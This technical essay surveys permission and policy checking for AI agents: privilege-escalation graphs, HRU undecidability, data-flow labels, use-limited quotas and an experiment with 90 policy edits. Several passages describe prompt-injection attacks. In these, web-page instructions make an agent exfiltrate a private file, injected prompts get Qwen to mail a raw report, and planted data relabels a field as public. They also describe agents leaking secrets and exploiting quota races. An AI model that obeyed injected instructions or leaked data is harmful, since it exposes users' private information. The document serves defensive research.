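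The arrows could also have appeared in the opposite order. If support could already take on reports, the dangerous edit would be moving the nightly report to the administrator role. That edit doesn't mention the agent or any of its tools. A check therefore has to recompute what every agent can reach after any change to the graph, including changes that seem to affect only other programs.

Existing tools often miss links. Hu and colleagues compared four and found that none fully covered any of the five ways to gain permissions. Pacu looks for 21 known patterns. PMapper follows chains of users and roles but not changes to code, so it would miss the second arrow in the retailer's graph. Their detector, TAC, found every escalation that the other tools missed, including some in real companies, and it reports an escalation only when it has a concrete path. But they extracted its 219 patterns by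 hand, so TAC can miss a path through a new AWS operation until someone adds the pattern.

### The safety question in general

The search through the retailer's graph always ends because there is a finite number of roles to add. It may not end if an agent can create new roles and the rules for granting permissions can take almost any form. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that no program can determine in every such case whether someone could eventually obtain a given right.

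They describe a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject, meaning a user or running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects and have columns of their own. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. People and programs change the table through commands such as this one:

```
give_read(owner, friend, file):
    if owner has "own" on file
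    then add "read" for friend on file
```

Commands can add and delete rights, and create and destroy subjects and objects. They can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent. The safety question is whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. One must first remove the people trusted to hold the right and not misuse it. Otherwise the answer is nearly always yes, because an owner can give the right away.

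The proof of undecidability builds a computer out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject that owns the next one along. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's state. A tape that holds W, X, Y and Z, with the machine in state q at the second cell, looks like this:

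```
subject 1:  W        owns subject 2
subject 2:  X, q     owns subject 3
subject 3:  Y        owns subject 4
subject 4:  Z, end
```

Suppose a Turing machine that reads X in state q must write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that one subject owns another and that the second has the rights X and q over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives the second subject the right Y and gives the first subject the right p. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state therefore appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no program can decide safety for every permission system.

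Restricting the commands can make the question decidable, though some restrictions that sound helpful make no difference.

| Restriction | Can a program always answer the safety question? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, like Zelkova's wildcard problem |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case |

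The result for systems without deletion comes from later work, summarized in Purdue University's *Safety Analysis in HRU*. Harrison and colleagues acknowledged that limiting each command to one change is too restrictive for most real systems, because a single command then can't both create a file and assign its owner. More practical restrictions may exist. According to *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013), Lipton and Snyder found a restricted system in which the time to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

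Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the 1976 proof for one-change commands. The proof ignored deletions, which can matter because the original definition counts deleting a right and then restoring it as a leak. Their corrected proof gives the same result. They also propose asking whether a right appears where the starting table did not have it, which is closer to what a team wants to know when comparing a new catalog with the old one.

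The undecidability result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. For an agent's permission catalog, it helps to keep the question simple. The retailer's search works because it has a fixed list of roles and assumes that the agent keeps every role it obtains. If an agent can create roles, a cautious check can treat it as already holding the strongest role it could create. This may raise false alarms, but it doesn't require predicting every role the agent might create. Limits on who may grant rights also help, because they remove arrows from the graph.

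### Tools that are risky only together

An agent can also cause harm without gaining any new role. The retailer might let its agent read customer records to answer questions, and later add a tool that sends mail to any address. Each tool has an ordinary use, but together they let the agent mail the records to a stranger. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a real case, reported by Snyk Labs, in which one MCP server fetched web pages and another could read local files. Instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent read a private file and send its contents to an attacker, even though each call looked valid by itself.

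Tools that could take part in such a chain are common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 of them (27.2%) had at least one such tool. A tool that reads web pages counts as a possible entry point for an attack even if it works as intended, so not all 370 servers are necessarily dangerous.

An escalation graph with single arrows cannot represent this risk properly, because neither tool leads to the leak by itself. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses arrows that can start from several capabilities at once:

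```
{read customer records, send mail to any address}  -->  leak customer records
```

The arrow applies only when the agent has everything in the braces. Under this rule, an agent with only the records tool or only the mail tool is safe, but an agent with both is not. Spera's proof that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one is as simple as this example, and Spera acknowledges that the result was already known in logic and security. The paper's practical contribution is a method for checking a whole catalog. As in the role graph, the program starts with the agent's tools, adds everything the arrows lead to, and repeats. The running time is proportional to the size of the rules. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) expresses the same rules in a database query language, so a program can update parts of the analysis after an edit instead of starting again.

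Spera also examined 900 recorded or constructed sequences of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once, as when a travel-booking program needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. This shows that such dependencies are common, but it does not show that they are dangerous. Spera works for a company that has filed a provisional patent on the method. The method can find only combinations that follow from rules somebody has written down.

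Even a complete list of dangerous pairs would often rule out too much. The retailer wants its agent to both read records and send mail, so banning that pair would make the agent much less useful. The retailer instead needs a rule about which data may go into which message.

### Rules that follow the data

Information-flow rules attach labels to data and restrict where data with a given label may go. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language that does this for agents. Each label has three parts: a sensitivity level such as Public or Confidential, a set of categories such as "credentials", and a mark that says whether the source is trusted. When a tool combines several pieces of data, the labels combine as follows:

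```
sensitivity of the result  =  the highest sensitivity among the inputs
categories of the result   =  all categories found in any input
trusted                    =  only if every input is trusted
```

Suppose the agent combines a Public product description with a Confidential customer record. The result is Confidential, so under a rule that allows only Public data into mail, the policy engine will stop the agent from mailing it. The agent can still use both tools to read the record and mail the description.

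Customers sometimes need to receive part of a record, so the system needs a way to lower a sensitivity label. In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice. A trusted program called Sanitize copies out the approved fields and labels the copy Public, while the original stays Confidential. Rules that checked only sensitivity would still let the agent mail unrelated Public text, or mail the right text to the wrong person. Further rules require that the message body come from Sanitize and that the address come from a particular directory lookup.

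All of this requires a lot of correct labeling. Someone has to classify every data source, state what each tool does and which data it reads, and specify how the label of its output depends on its inputs. Sanitize also has to remove the secrets it is meant to remove, because changing a label doesn't take them out of the text. The comparison of old and new catalogs should include these declarations, because marking a tool's output as Public can let data reach the outside even if the list of allowed tools stays the same.

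Language models make tracking harder because text a model writes may draw on anything it has read. The cautious approach is to treat that text as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data the model has seen, but a support agent that had opened one customer record could then send almost no mail. Agenra reduces the problem by having the agent refer to stored results by an identifier instead of copying them, so the engine can identify exactly which data a call uses.

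Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, measured how often agents spread secrets when nobody is attacking them. They gave five models 147 office and programming tasks, with tools from eight MCP servers, for 3,615 runs in total. They planted fake passwords and keys in the files, databases and web pages, then used a program to search the agents' later actions for those strings. The main measure covers tasks where the agent could have left the secrets out, such as writing a summary or a script. On these tasks, the rate of spreading secrets ranged from 11.5% for GPT-5.2 to 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7, even though MiniMax-M2.7 was also the best at completing the tasks.

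Whether secrets spread depended more on the route the data took than on the model. When GPT-5.4 copied information from a web page into a local file or database, secrets spread in 74.4% of runs, including runs where the task required copying everything. When it worked near secrets that the task didn't need, they never spread. This suggests a team could begin by labeling data on a few risky routes instead of classifying everything at once.

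Detailed instructions helped some models a great deal. They reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 13.9% to 0.3% on the tasks where it could have left secrets out. MiniMax-M2.7's rate on all risky tasks fell only from 50.9% to 26.9%. A short general reminder did little for any of the three models tested.

Li and colleagues also tested a guard outside the model that tracked secrets and blocked calls that would write them elsewhere. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web-page route, in 39 pairs of runs, one with the guard and one without. The guard reduced the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. Secrets still got through in about half of the guarded runs, so tracking data outside the model is not necessarily reliable.

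The tests can both overstate and understate the problem. They count a password copied to another file on the same computer, which is usually less serious than one mailed to a stranger, and none of the eight servers handled mail. They also miss any secret that an agent encoded or described in its own words, because the search looked for exact strings of at least ten characters.

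## Permissions that can be used only a set number of times

Rules that follow the data can keep an agent from mailing a customer's record, but they don't limit how many times it may mail the same harmless message. The same gap allows the two $400 refunds on one order. To close it, the retailer has to grant permission for a set number of uses, such as one refund per order. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues) called such authority consumable and gave the example of permission to open a door once. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents in which each permission carries a budget, and its sample banking policy gives `send_money` a budget of 1.

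When a permission can be used only a set number of times, the policy engine can allow a request and refuse the same request a minute later. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) calls a policy stateless if its decisions depend only on the request, and stateful if they also depend on records that change, such as what a team has already spent today. The solver comparison described earlier suits only stateless policies.

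### A wider grant that blocks a workflow

Agenra, the policy language that labels data, also supports permissions with limited uses. An application gives the agent a list of grants, each permitting certain actions up to a set number of times, called its quota. For each call, Agenra goes down the list and deducts one use from the first matching grant that has any left, a rule called first-fit. If no matching grant has uses left, Agenra refuses the call.

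Shivakumar and colleagues use the example of a task in which an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. An editor then widens grant 1 to cover either object:

```
old:   grant 1: delete B         one use
       grant 2: delete A         one use

new:   grant 1: delete A or B    one use
       grant 2: delete A         one use
```

| Calls | Old grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | B uses grant 1, A uses grant 2 | B uses grant 1, A uses grant 2 |
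| A, then B | A uses grant 2, B uses grant 1 | A uses grant 1, **Agenra refuses B** |
| A, then A | A uses grant 2, Agenra refuses the repeat | A uses grant 1, **the repeat uses grant 2** |

The editor only added an object to a grant, but the agent can no longer delete A and then B. It can also now delete A twice, which the task forbids. Comparing single requests would show no difference, because both versions allow a request to delete A and a request to delete B. A test run could also miss both problems if the agent deleted B first. Agents choose the order of their calls as they work, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The same loss appeared when Shivakumar and colleagues ran two language models, Qwen and Hermes, on tasks with overlapping grants.

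### Keeping old workflows and excluding forbidden ones

A team that revises such a policy has to ask whether the new version keeps every workflow that the old one allowed. It also has to ask whether the new version allows any workflow that the task forbids. Write Runs(P) for the set of call sequences that policy P allows from the start of a task, and Forbidden for the sequences the team has ruled out. The two properties are then

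```
preservation:   every sequence in Runs(old) is also in Runs(new)
safety:         no sequence in Runs(new) is in Forbidden
```

A revision to the deletion policy can have either property without the other.

| Revision to the old grants | Keeps every old workflow? | Allows a forbidden one? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two grants | yes | no |
| Add another grant for A at the end | yes | yes: A twice |
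| Remove the grant for A | no | no |
| Widen the grant for B to cover A or B | no: loses A, then B | yes: A twice |

A hasty repair to a broken workflow can make the policy less safe. Suppose the editor who widened the grant for B notices that "A, then B" has stopped working and adds another grant for B at the end. The workflow succeeds again, but the agent can now delete A and also delete B twice.

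Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap also treats the two kinds of error separately. Its analyzer reports both dangerous combinations of permissions that an agent could still hold and legitimate workflows that conflicting rules make impossible. In their own banking policy, the analyzer found a permission that no agent could obtain.

### Matching the old counters with the new ones

A team could test preservation by trying every sequence of calls, but the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. Agenra compares counters instead. Each grant has a counter for the number of times the agent has used it. A proof of preservation, called a simulation, is a list of pairs, each of which matches one state of the old counters with one state of the new counters. The list has to pass two tests:

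1. It includes the starting pair, in which every counter is at zero.
2. For every pair on the list, and every call that the old policy would allow at that point, the new policy allows the call too. The counters after the call form another pair on the list.

Any workflow that the old policy allows begins at the starting pair, and each call leads to another pair on the list. At every pair on the list, the new policy allows every call that the old one allows, so it allows the whole workflow, however long it is.

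The widened deletion policy fails after one call. The counters below give the uses of grant 1 and grant 2, in that order.

| Step | Old counters | New counters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Delete A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Delete B | 1, 1 | refused |

Any list that includes the starting pair must also include the pair after "delete A". In that second pair, the old policy allows deleting B and the new one refuses it, so no list can pass the second test.

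A quota increase always passes. At the start, every grant has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old one. Suppose the old policy charges a call to grant 5. The new policy also has a use left in grant 5, so first-fit charges the call to grant 5 or an earlier grant. If it charges grant 5, both policies lose one use there, and the new one still has at least as many left. If it charges an earlier grant, such as grant 3, the old policy must have no uses left in grant 3, or it would have charged the call there too. The new policy therefore still has at least as many uses left in every grant, and the same argument applies to the next call.

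Adding a grant at the end is safe for old workflows because first-fit reaches it only when all the earlier grants have failed, which is when the old policy would have refused the call. Swapping two neighboring grants also changes nothing if they are independent, meaning that no call could match both. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example that combines these steps, with one use per grant unless marked:

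```
old:   {A or B},  {A or C},  {D}
new:   {D},  {A or B} twice,  {A or C}
```

Only the grant for D moves past other grants, and it shares no object with them. The two grants that both cover A keep their order, so the revision passes. Agenra's checker rejects a swap of those two, because it could change which grant a use of A counts against.

For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a list of pairs and Lean checks it, so an error in the proposal cannot produce a false certificate. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that the certificates also hold with Agenra's other rules in place, such as those on data labels and approvals, as long as those rules stay fixed and the tools return the same results under both versions. In their timing tests, the median check of a revision took between 70 and 142 milliseconds. The checker may reject a revision that loses no workflow,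 because it tests one effect at a time and so considers counter states that no real call with several effects would reach.

The underlying theorem applies to any two policies, so a team could also swap the old and new versions. A certificate would then prove that the revision allows no new sequence of calls, which is what a check for widening has to show. Shivakumar and colleagues use the certificates to protect old workflows and run a separate search for forbidden ones.

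### Why a better charging rule is not enough

In the deletion example, the new policy could have saved "A, then B" by charging grant 2 for A. It's tempting to blame first-fit and look for a better rule, but no rule that knows only the calls so far can always choose correctly. Suppose an agent has two grants, each with one use:

```
grant 1: A or B
grant 2: A or C
```

The workflows "A, then B" and "A, then C" are both possible with these grants. Both start with A, so when A runs, the charging rule has the same input for either workflow and must choose the same grant. Charging grant 1 leaves nothing for B, and charging grant 2 leaves nothing for C, so under any rule one of the two workflows fails.

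This is a small case of a theorem in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (Barth and Mitchell, 2006), which studies the licenses that digital music players enforce. The paper proves that every rule that counts each use against a grant as it happens will sometimes allow a sequence under one license and refuse it under a more flexible one. In the example above, suppose the rule counts A against grant 1. If grant 1 is narrowed to B alone, A can use only grant 2, so "A, then B", which was refused under the original license, now succeeds. If the rule instead counts A against grant 2, narrowing grant 2 to C alone has the same effect on "A, then C".

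Shivakumar and colleagues tried a music example from Barth and Mitchell's paper. The license allows one play of song a, b or c, and one play of song d before a certain date. An industry standard requires the player to use dated rights first. If the publisher widens the dated right to cover a or d, a listener who plays a uses up that right and can't play d afterwards. The number of allowed sequences of at most two plays rises from 11 to 15, but only 10 of the original 11 are still allowed.

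Barth and Mitchell proposed two solutions. One restricts licenses to a class on which a charging rule can avoid the problem. The other lets the player revise earlier charges, so that when B arrives, the charge for A moves to the other grant. For an agent's policy, moving charges would restore "A, then B" in the deletion example, but the agent could still delete A twice because two grants cover it. Preventing that requires a separate limit on deletions of A. Shivakumar and colleagues instead keep first-fit, which at least makes it predictable which grant is charged, and check each policy revision.

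### What the checks found

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the certificates on 51 revisions. These included all 24 orderings of a policy with four grants, along with edits that added or removed grants or changed their quotas, resources or arguments. A separately written program explored every allowed sequence of calls and found that 21 revisions preserved all old workflows and 30 did not. The checks certified exactly those 21, and replays confirmed a lost workflow for each of the other 30.

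Sixteen of the 21 revisions passed as quota increases, added grants or independent reorderings, and the other five needed a simulation. Two of those five widened the resources that a grant covered, and both violated the separate safety rules even though they kept every old workflow. The perfect score is encouraging, but the authors wrote the revisions themselves, and it is still unknown how many edits to real policies the checks could certify.

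They also made 67 systematic changes to policies and searched each result for a forbidden run and a useful one.

| Result of the change | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Allows a forbidden run | 5 |
| Loses useful work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| Neither answer changes | 31 |
| Agenra cannot parse the policy | 7 |

Lost work was more than three times as common as new forbidden runs, although systematic changes don't necessarily resemble the mistakes people make. The 31 policies with no change in either answer may still have problems, because the search checked only whether at least one useful run remained. A policy could lose one workflow and still count as unchanged if another survived.

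One revision came from a real application, Dyad, an open-source program for building apps with AI. Dyad's *Basic Agent free quota increased to 10 messages* announced that free users could send its agent ten messages instead of five. Agenra's checker certified the increase. In a model with two chats, the old quota allows 63 sequences of messages, including the empty one, and the new quota allows 2,047, including all of those 63. Unlike the model, Dyad returns a use when a message fails and resets the quota after a time. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages, sent one at a time, before the quota resets.

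A later release note, Dyad's *More free Basic Agent messages, build verification in Agent mode*, announced another increase, to 20 messages a day. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a spending limit that users can raise mid-session, when the agent reaches it. A preservation check would pass every such increase, so someone still has to decide whether the additional use is acceptable.

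In the earlier task of sending Alice the public part of a private report, the agent may look up her address once and send the report once. Raising either quota from one to two keeps every workflow, and both edits receive a certificate. The higher lookup quota lets the agent check the address again. The higher send quota lets it send the report a second time if a reviewer approves, which is wrong only because of the rule that Alice should get the report once.

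Agenra finds the second send by searching possible workflows up to a chosen length. A search of up to eight steps, counting calls and approvals, found no violation when one send was allowed, but found the repeated send when two were allowed. The search took 0.8 seconds for six steps and about two and a half minutes for eight, because the number of possibilities rose from about 67,000 to 12 million. Searching for forbidden workflows is therefore practical only for short tasks, although a certificate protects old workflows of any length.

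Shivakumar and colleagues also attacked live agents with instructions to mail the raw report. Without a guard, Qwen sent it in 15 of 20 attacks and Hermes in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it. Their handwritten guard did equally well. Agenra's advantage here is that its limits are declarations that a program can compare after an edit, whereas the limits in a handwritten guard are in ordinary code.

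### When a use counts

Agenra counts a use of a permission before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. If the mail server is down, the agent may lose its only permission to send the report. Bowers and colleagues treated losing uses this way as a serious problem, particularly for permission to spend money. But restoring the use after every apparent failure is also dangerous, because the message may have gone out even if no reply came back.

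Agents often propose a risky action again when they are unsure whether the first attempt succeeded. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran three families of models through 10,152 trials with this uncertainty. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of trials, and in 58.0% of those where the confirmation had gone missing. Single-use tokens did not prevent a second payment, because the system issued a new token for each proposal. Xu and colleagues prevented it by keeping a permanent record of the user's approval and how often the agent had used it. The payment service also has to recognize a retry, or it may pay twice for the same approved use.

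Agenra's proofs assume that one call finishes before the next begins, and its software uses a lock to enforce this. Without such protection, a correct policy can still let agents exceed a limit. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each ask to spend one more. Both checks read 9 credits spent and pass, so the team spends 11. Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of race in *Token Budgets*, with several agents sharing a spending counter. The unlocked counter exceeded its limit in all 30 trials, while a properly locked one never did.

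Agents can also multiply a quota by delegating work. AgentCap requires that a helper's allowance be no larger than the delegating agent's, but this is not enough if both can spend the full amount. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that subtracts the helper's allowance from the delegating agent's, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one.

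All these counts depend on knowing what each call does. Agenra counts the effects that a tool's developer declares. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a batch tool with too few declared effects carried out a deletion that was not counted against any grant.

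## What a check on the policy text misses: an experiment with 90 edits

Data labels, like the effects that a tool's developer declares, are stored outside the rules but change what the rules do. A rule about confidential fields applies to whichever fields carry that label at the time. Lee and Lee tested whether a gateway could mask confidential fields in trade documents, and also studied how labels affect the review of policy changes. They made 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement, computed what each one changed, and recorded whether a program that compares policy texts would have flagged it for closer review.

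### The agreement and the requests

The agreement covers a certificate of origin, a customs document with ten fields in three sensitivity classes.

| Class | Contents | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Public details of the shipment | Certificate number, date of issue, country of origin, tariff code |
| F1 | Amounts | Declared value, gross weight, quantity |
| F2 | Companies involved | Producer, exporter, consignee (the recipient of the goods) |

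The receiving company's agent may read F0 and F1 fields for customs clearance, except the declared value, which a separate prohibition covers. It may pass work to one level of sub-agents. The data's owner sets an upper limit, called a ceiling, that restricts these sub-agents to F0 fields. The agreement also imposes duties, which the system must carry out when it allows a request. One duty is to remove F2 values from tool results before they reach the model.

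An agreement this small has few enough possible requests to try them all:

```
7 requesters × 8 purposes × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512
```

The requesters are the company, its agent, three levels of sub-agents, and an outside organization with an agent of its own. Two of the eight actions always disclose the same data. Each of the other six lets the requester choose among 1,025 selections of fields, made up of the 1,024 subsets of the ten fields and one selection for an unregistered field. Lee and Lee's evaluator decided all 344,512 requests before and after every edit and evaluated the duties separately, so it made a complete semantic comparison without a solver.

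Of the 90 edits, 75 had some effect. Sixty-two changed which requests the agreement allows, and 13 only weakened a duty. Comparing only the allowed requests would give the result "equivalent" for those 13, because the agent may make the same requests as before, even though it receives more in the replies. A check for agents therefore has to compare duties as well as permissions.

Fifteen edits changed nothing. Most of these loosened the ceiling where the agreement was already stricter. For example, letting sub-agents act for more purposes has no effect while the agreement permits only customs clearance.

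### Sorting edits by their wording

Lee and Lee's classifier compares the policy text before and after an edit. It flags the edit if it adds a permission, loosens a constraint, removes a prohibition or duty, introduces a new holder of a permission, raises the limit on delegation depth, or changes a duty's target. A flagged edit needs two approvers, and any other edit goes through ordinary review.

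Three of the conditions can be read narrowly or broadly, and Lee and Lee fixed both readings before the experiment.

| Condition | As worded | Covering any relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a prohibition or duty | Deletes it | Deletes, disables or narrows it |
| Introduces an agent as holder of a permission | Names a new agent | Names any new agent or organization |
| Deepens the delegation ceiling | Allows more levels of sub-agents | Loosens any limit in the ceiling, or removes it |

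The table below gives the results. "Missed" means that an edit had an effect and the classifier did not flag it.

| Kind of edit | Edits | Changed allowed requests | Weakened a duty | Missed, as worded | Missed, any relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Widen a constraint | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove or narrow a prohibition | 24 | 19 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Delete, disable or narrow a duty | 13 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
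| Change who holds a permission | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Relax the ceiling | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move a field to a less sensitive class | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **90** | **62** | **19** | **39** | **6** |

Excluding the six relabelings, 69 edits to the policy text had an effect, and the conditions as worded missed 33 of them. Eighteen of the misses were prohibitions that an edit narrowed instead of deleting. For example, limiting the ban on reading the declared value to some purposes does not count as having "removed a prohibition", but it lets the agent read the value for the purpose the ban no longer covers. Adding a condition to a forbid rule in Cedar can widen authority in the same way. The other misses were ten disabled or narrowed duties, four permissions given to an organization instead of an agent, and one ceiling that let sub-agents read another class of data.

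The broad reading missed none of the 69, but it also flagged all 15 edits that changed nothing, whereas the narrow reading flagged two of those. All 84 text edits in the experiment were attempts to relax something, so a program that flagged every edit would have scored the same as the broad reading. The experiment included no routine edits, such as tightened limits, so it can't show how many false alarms the broad reading would cause in ordinary use.

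A semantic comparison would have cleared the 15 harmless edits. Clearing them would not miss any widening, provided the check runs on every edit. Some of them could contribute to a later widening, since a loosened ceiling takes effect once somebody permits more purposes, but a comparison of the catalog before and after that later edit would also show the sub-agents' new requests.

For some edits, a text comparison cannot show whether the policy became looser. If an editor splits one rule into two or replaces one comparison operator with another, the classifier treats the change as a relaxation. This is cautious, but a team that often reorganizes its rules would get many alarms that a solver could have resolved.

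Matching text also depends on spelling. An agent that drafts policies could hide confidential data in a policy's notes, so Lee and Lee added a rule that rejects drafts containing that data. In a separate test, the rule detected a confidential value in all five places where they inserted it, even when they changed its capitals and spacing. When they replaced the spaces with hyphens, the rule missed the value in two of the five places.

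### Moving one field to another class

The six remaining edits changed no policy text. If someone moves the consignee from F2 to F0, for example, the agent can now request it alone or with any combination of the six fields it could already read (the four in F0, plus quantity and gross weight). That makes 2⁶ = 64 new requests. A sub-agent, which could already read four fields, gains 2⁴ = 16.

```
agent:       2^6 = 64
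sub-agent:   2^4 = 16
total:             80 newly allowed requests
```

Lee and Lee's evaluator reported exactly these numbers. Moving the consignee to F1 instead adds only the agent's 64 requests, because the ceiling keeps sub-agents out of F1.

The relabeling also weakens the anonymization duty, which now covers two fields instead of three. The duty still runs on every request, so an operator who checks it will see it working, but nothing records that it now leaves the consignee's name in place.

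An approver could easily mistake the edit for a label correction. The edit could also be deliberate. In Lee and Lee's design, an agent proposes the labels after looking at column names and sample values, so an attacker who can write to that data could plant an instruction there to label the consignee as public.

The remedy is to flag every change of class, whether it makes the label stricter or looser. This rule flags all six relabelings by definition, so the experiment confirms only that the rule works as defined. Flagging both directions makes sense because a stricter label can also reduce protection. If a duty requires the system to log every use of F1 data, moving gross weight up to F2 ends the logging for that field. The rule also adds review work. In an earlier test, it flagged all 30 harmless edits that moved a field to a stricter class.

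### Comparing rules and labels together

The usual solver comparison misses the relabeling too, because it checks both policies against the same labels. Write Allow(P, L) for the requests that policy P allows when the labels are L. The comparison searches for a solution to

```
Allow(new policy, L) ∧ ¬Allow(old policy, L)
```

When the two policies are identical, this has the form X ∧ ¬X, which no request can satisfy. To detect the relabeling, each side needs the labels that were in force with it:

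```
Allow(new policy, new labels) ∧ ¬Allow(old policy, old labels)
```

One solution to this formula is a request by the agent to read the origin country and the consignee for customs clearance. Under the old labels, the consignee is in F2, so the agreement forbids the request. Under the new labels, both fields are in F0, so the agreement allows it.

To make this comparison, a team has to save the labels with each version of the policy and repeat the check whenever a label changes. That is easy for ten fields, but staff at the retailer may relabel hundreds of products in a week. Every removed "limited edition" label would produce a witness, and most would be legitimate. The retailer would then need to decide which labels matter enough for somebody to approve each change. For trade data, Lee and Lee propose a central registry that holds the classes and lists every agreement a relabeling affects,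 so that people can review those agreements again. They have modeled the registry but not built it.

Definitions of terms need the same treatment. The policies in Lee and Lee's setting use JSON-LD, a format in which a separate context file defines each short term. Editing that file can change what a policy requires even if the policy text stays the same. The 90 edits did not include this kind of change.

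Another solution is to make the labels part of the policy. *Mutation Analysis of NGAC Policies* (Chen, Dubrovenski and Xu, 2021) describes Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an American standard that does this. An NGAC policy is a graph that contains both the permissions and each object's categories. In the paper's example of a law firm, attorneys may write to and delete anything in the category NewCase, but may only write to objects in Case1. Putting an object from Case1 in NewCase as well would let attorneys delete it. This adds a line to the graph, so a comparison of the two versions would include the change. But NGAC also has rules that change the graph automatically when certain events occur, so an agent's permissions can grow without anyone editing the policy.

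### How far the results generalize

Lee and Lee froze the evaluator, the classifiers and the program that generates edits before producing any edits, and ran the experiment once. This experiment replaced an earlier version in which an audit had found repeated edits, edits that were supposed to widen authority but did not, and an evaluator that ignored prohibitions. The new counts are exact for these 90 edits to this agreement.

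The experiment's counts do not estimate how often real edits widen access. Lee and Lee designed the edits to relax the agreement, so it was likely that many would have an effect, and 75 of 90 did. They also chose how many edits of each kind to include, which strongly influences the totals. The conditions as worded missed 48% of the effective text edits, but would have missed 30% without the prohibition edits. They applied each edit separately to the same starting agreement, so the experiment doesn't cover combinations, and an edit that changed nothing here might widen a different agreement. The experiment does establish that relabeling can widen access through the ordinary operation of the rules, without a software bug or a misbehaving model.

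One of the two authors wrote the edits, the evaluator and the classifiers. If that author misunderstood how a prohibition should work, all three could contain the same mistake. A second evaluator agreed with the first on every request in a separate practice domain, which guards against programming errors but not against a shared misunderstanding. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) illustrates why outside tests matter. It froze a suite of twelve checks on software that supports agents, then had a critical reader who had not seen the test data specify ten faults. The suite caught five, but the reader was trying to defeat it, so the detection rate for ordinary faults may well be higher.

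Lee and Lee did not run change-impact analysis, the comparison that Margrave performs, because they had no validated way to translate their agreement into Margrave's language. Margrave would find no difference in the relabelings, since it would receive two identical policies. For the text edits, any tool that translated the agreement correctly would find the same 56 that changed allowed requests, because Lee and Lee's evaluator had already compared every request. The experiment does not show whether an existing tool could translate the agreement correctly.

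### Detection rates in other experiments

Researchers have deliberately put faults into access policies for two decades, mostly to measure how good a set of tests is. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of a policy, each with one small change, and counts how many copies lead to a different decision than the original on at least one test request.

Martin and Xie (2006), in *Toward Systematic Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied 14 kinds of change to 11 policies in XACML, the language Margrave analyzes. Fifty random requests per policy detected 47% of the changes on average, and a smaller subset of them detected 38%. Requests built with Margrave's help detected 59%. On a conference-management policy, the random requests detected nothing because none matched any rule. The tests found at least 90% of deleted rules, but under 11% of changes to the setting that decides which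 rule wins when two conflict. Changing that setting from "deny wins" to "permit wins" is a small edit that can cancel every prohibition in a policy.

A solver can do much better by constructing a request for each change, as Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020) showed in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*. One of their examples is a policy for the HR and IT departments in which a permit wins over a deny. It permits directors and deputy directors, and denies guests who are off campus. Suppose a mistake turns that deny into a permit. A request reveals the mistake only if it meets three conditions:

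1. It reaches the changed rule, so the person must be in HR or IT.
2. It makes the changed rule give a different answer, so the person must be a guest who is off campus.
3. The difference survives to the final decision, so the person can't be a director or deputy director, whom the policy permits anyway.

A random request is unlikely to meet all three, but a solver can search for one that does. If none exists, the change has no effect. Xu, Shrestha and Shen's method found a request for every change that had an effect, in all the policies they tried. This is expected in theory if the solver is reliable, so the useful finding is that the search always finished. The strongest earlier method, which tests each condition in a rule separately, detected as few as 50% of the changes in some policies.

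Older comparison tools didn't always finish. In Martin and Xie's *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, one such tool, Margrave, compared each policy with versions in which one rule's decision was reversed, but it could not finish in a reasonable time for two of the five policies, one of which had only 21 rules. Running time depends more on the number of conditions and possible values than on the number of rules.

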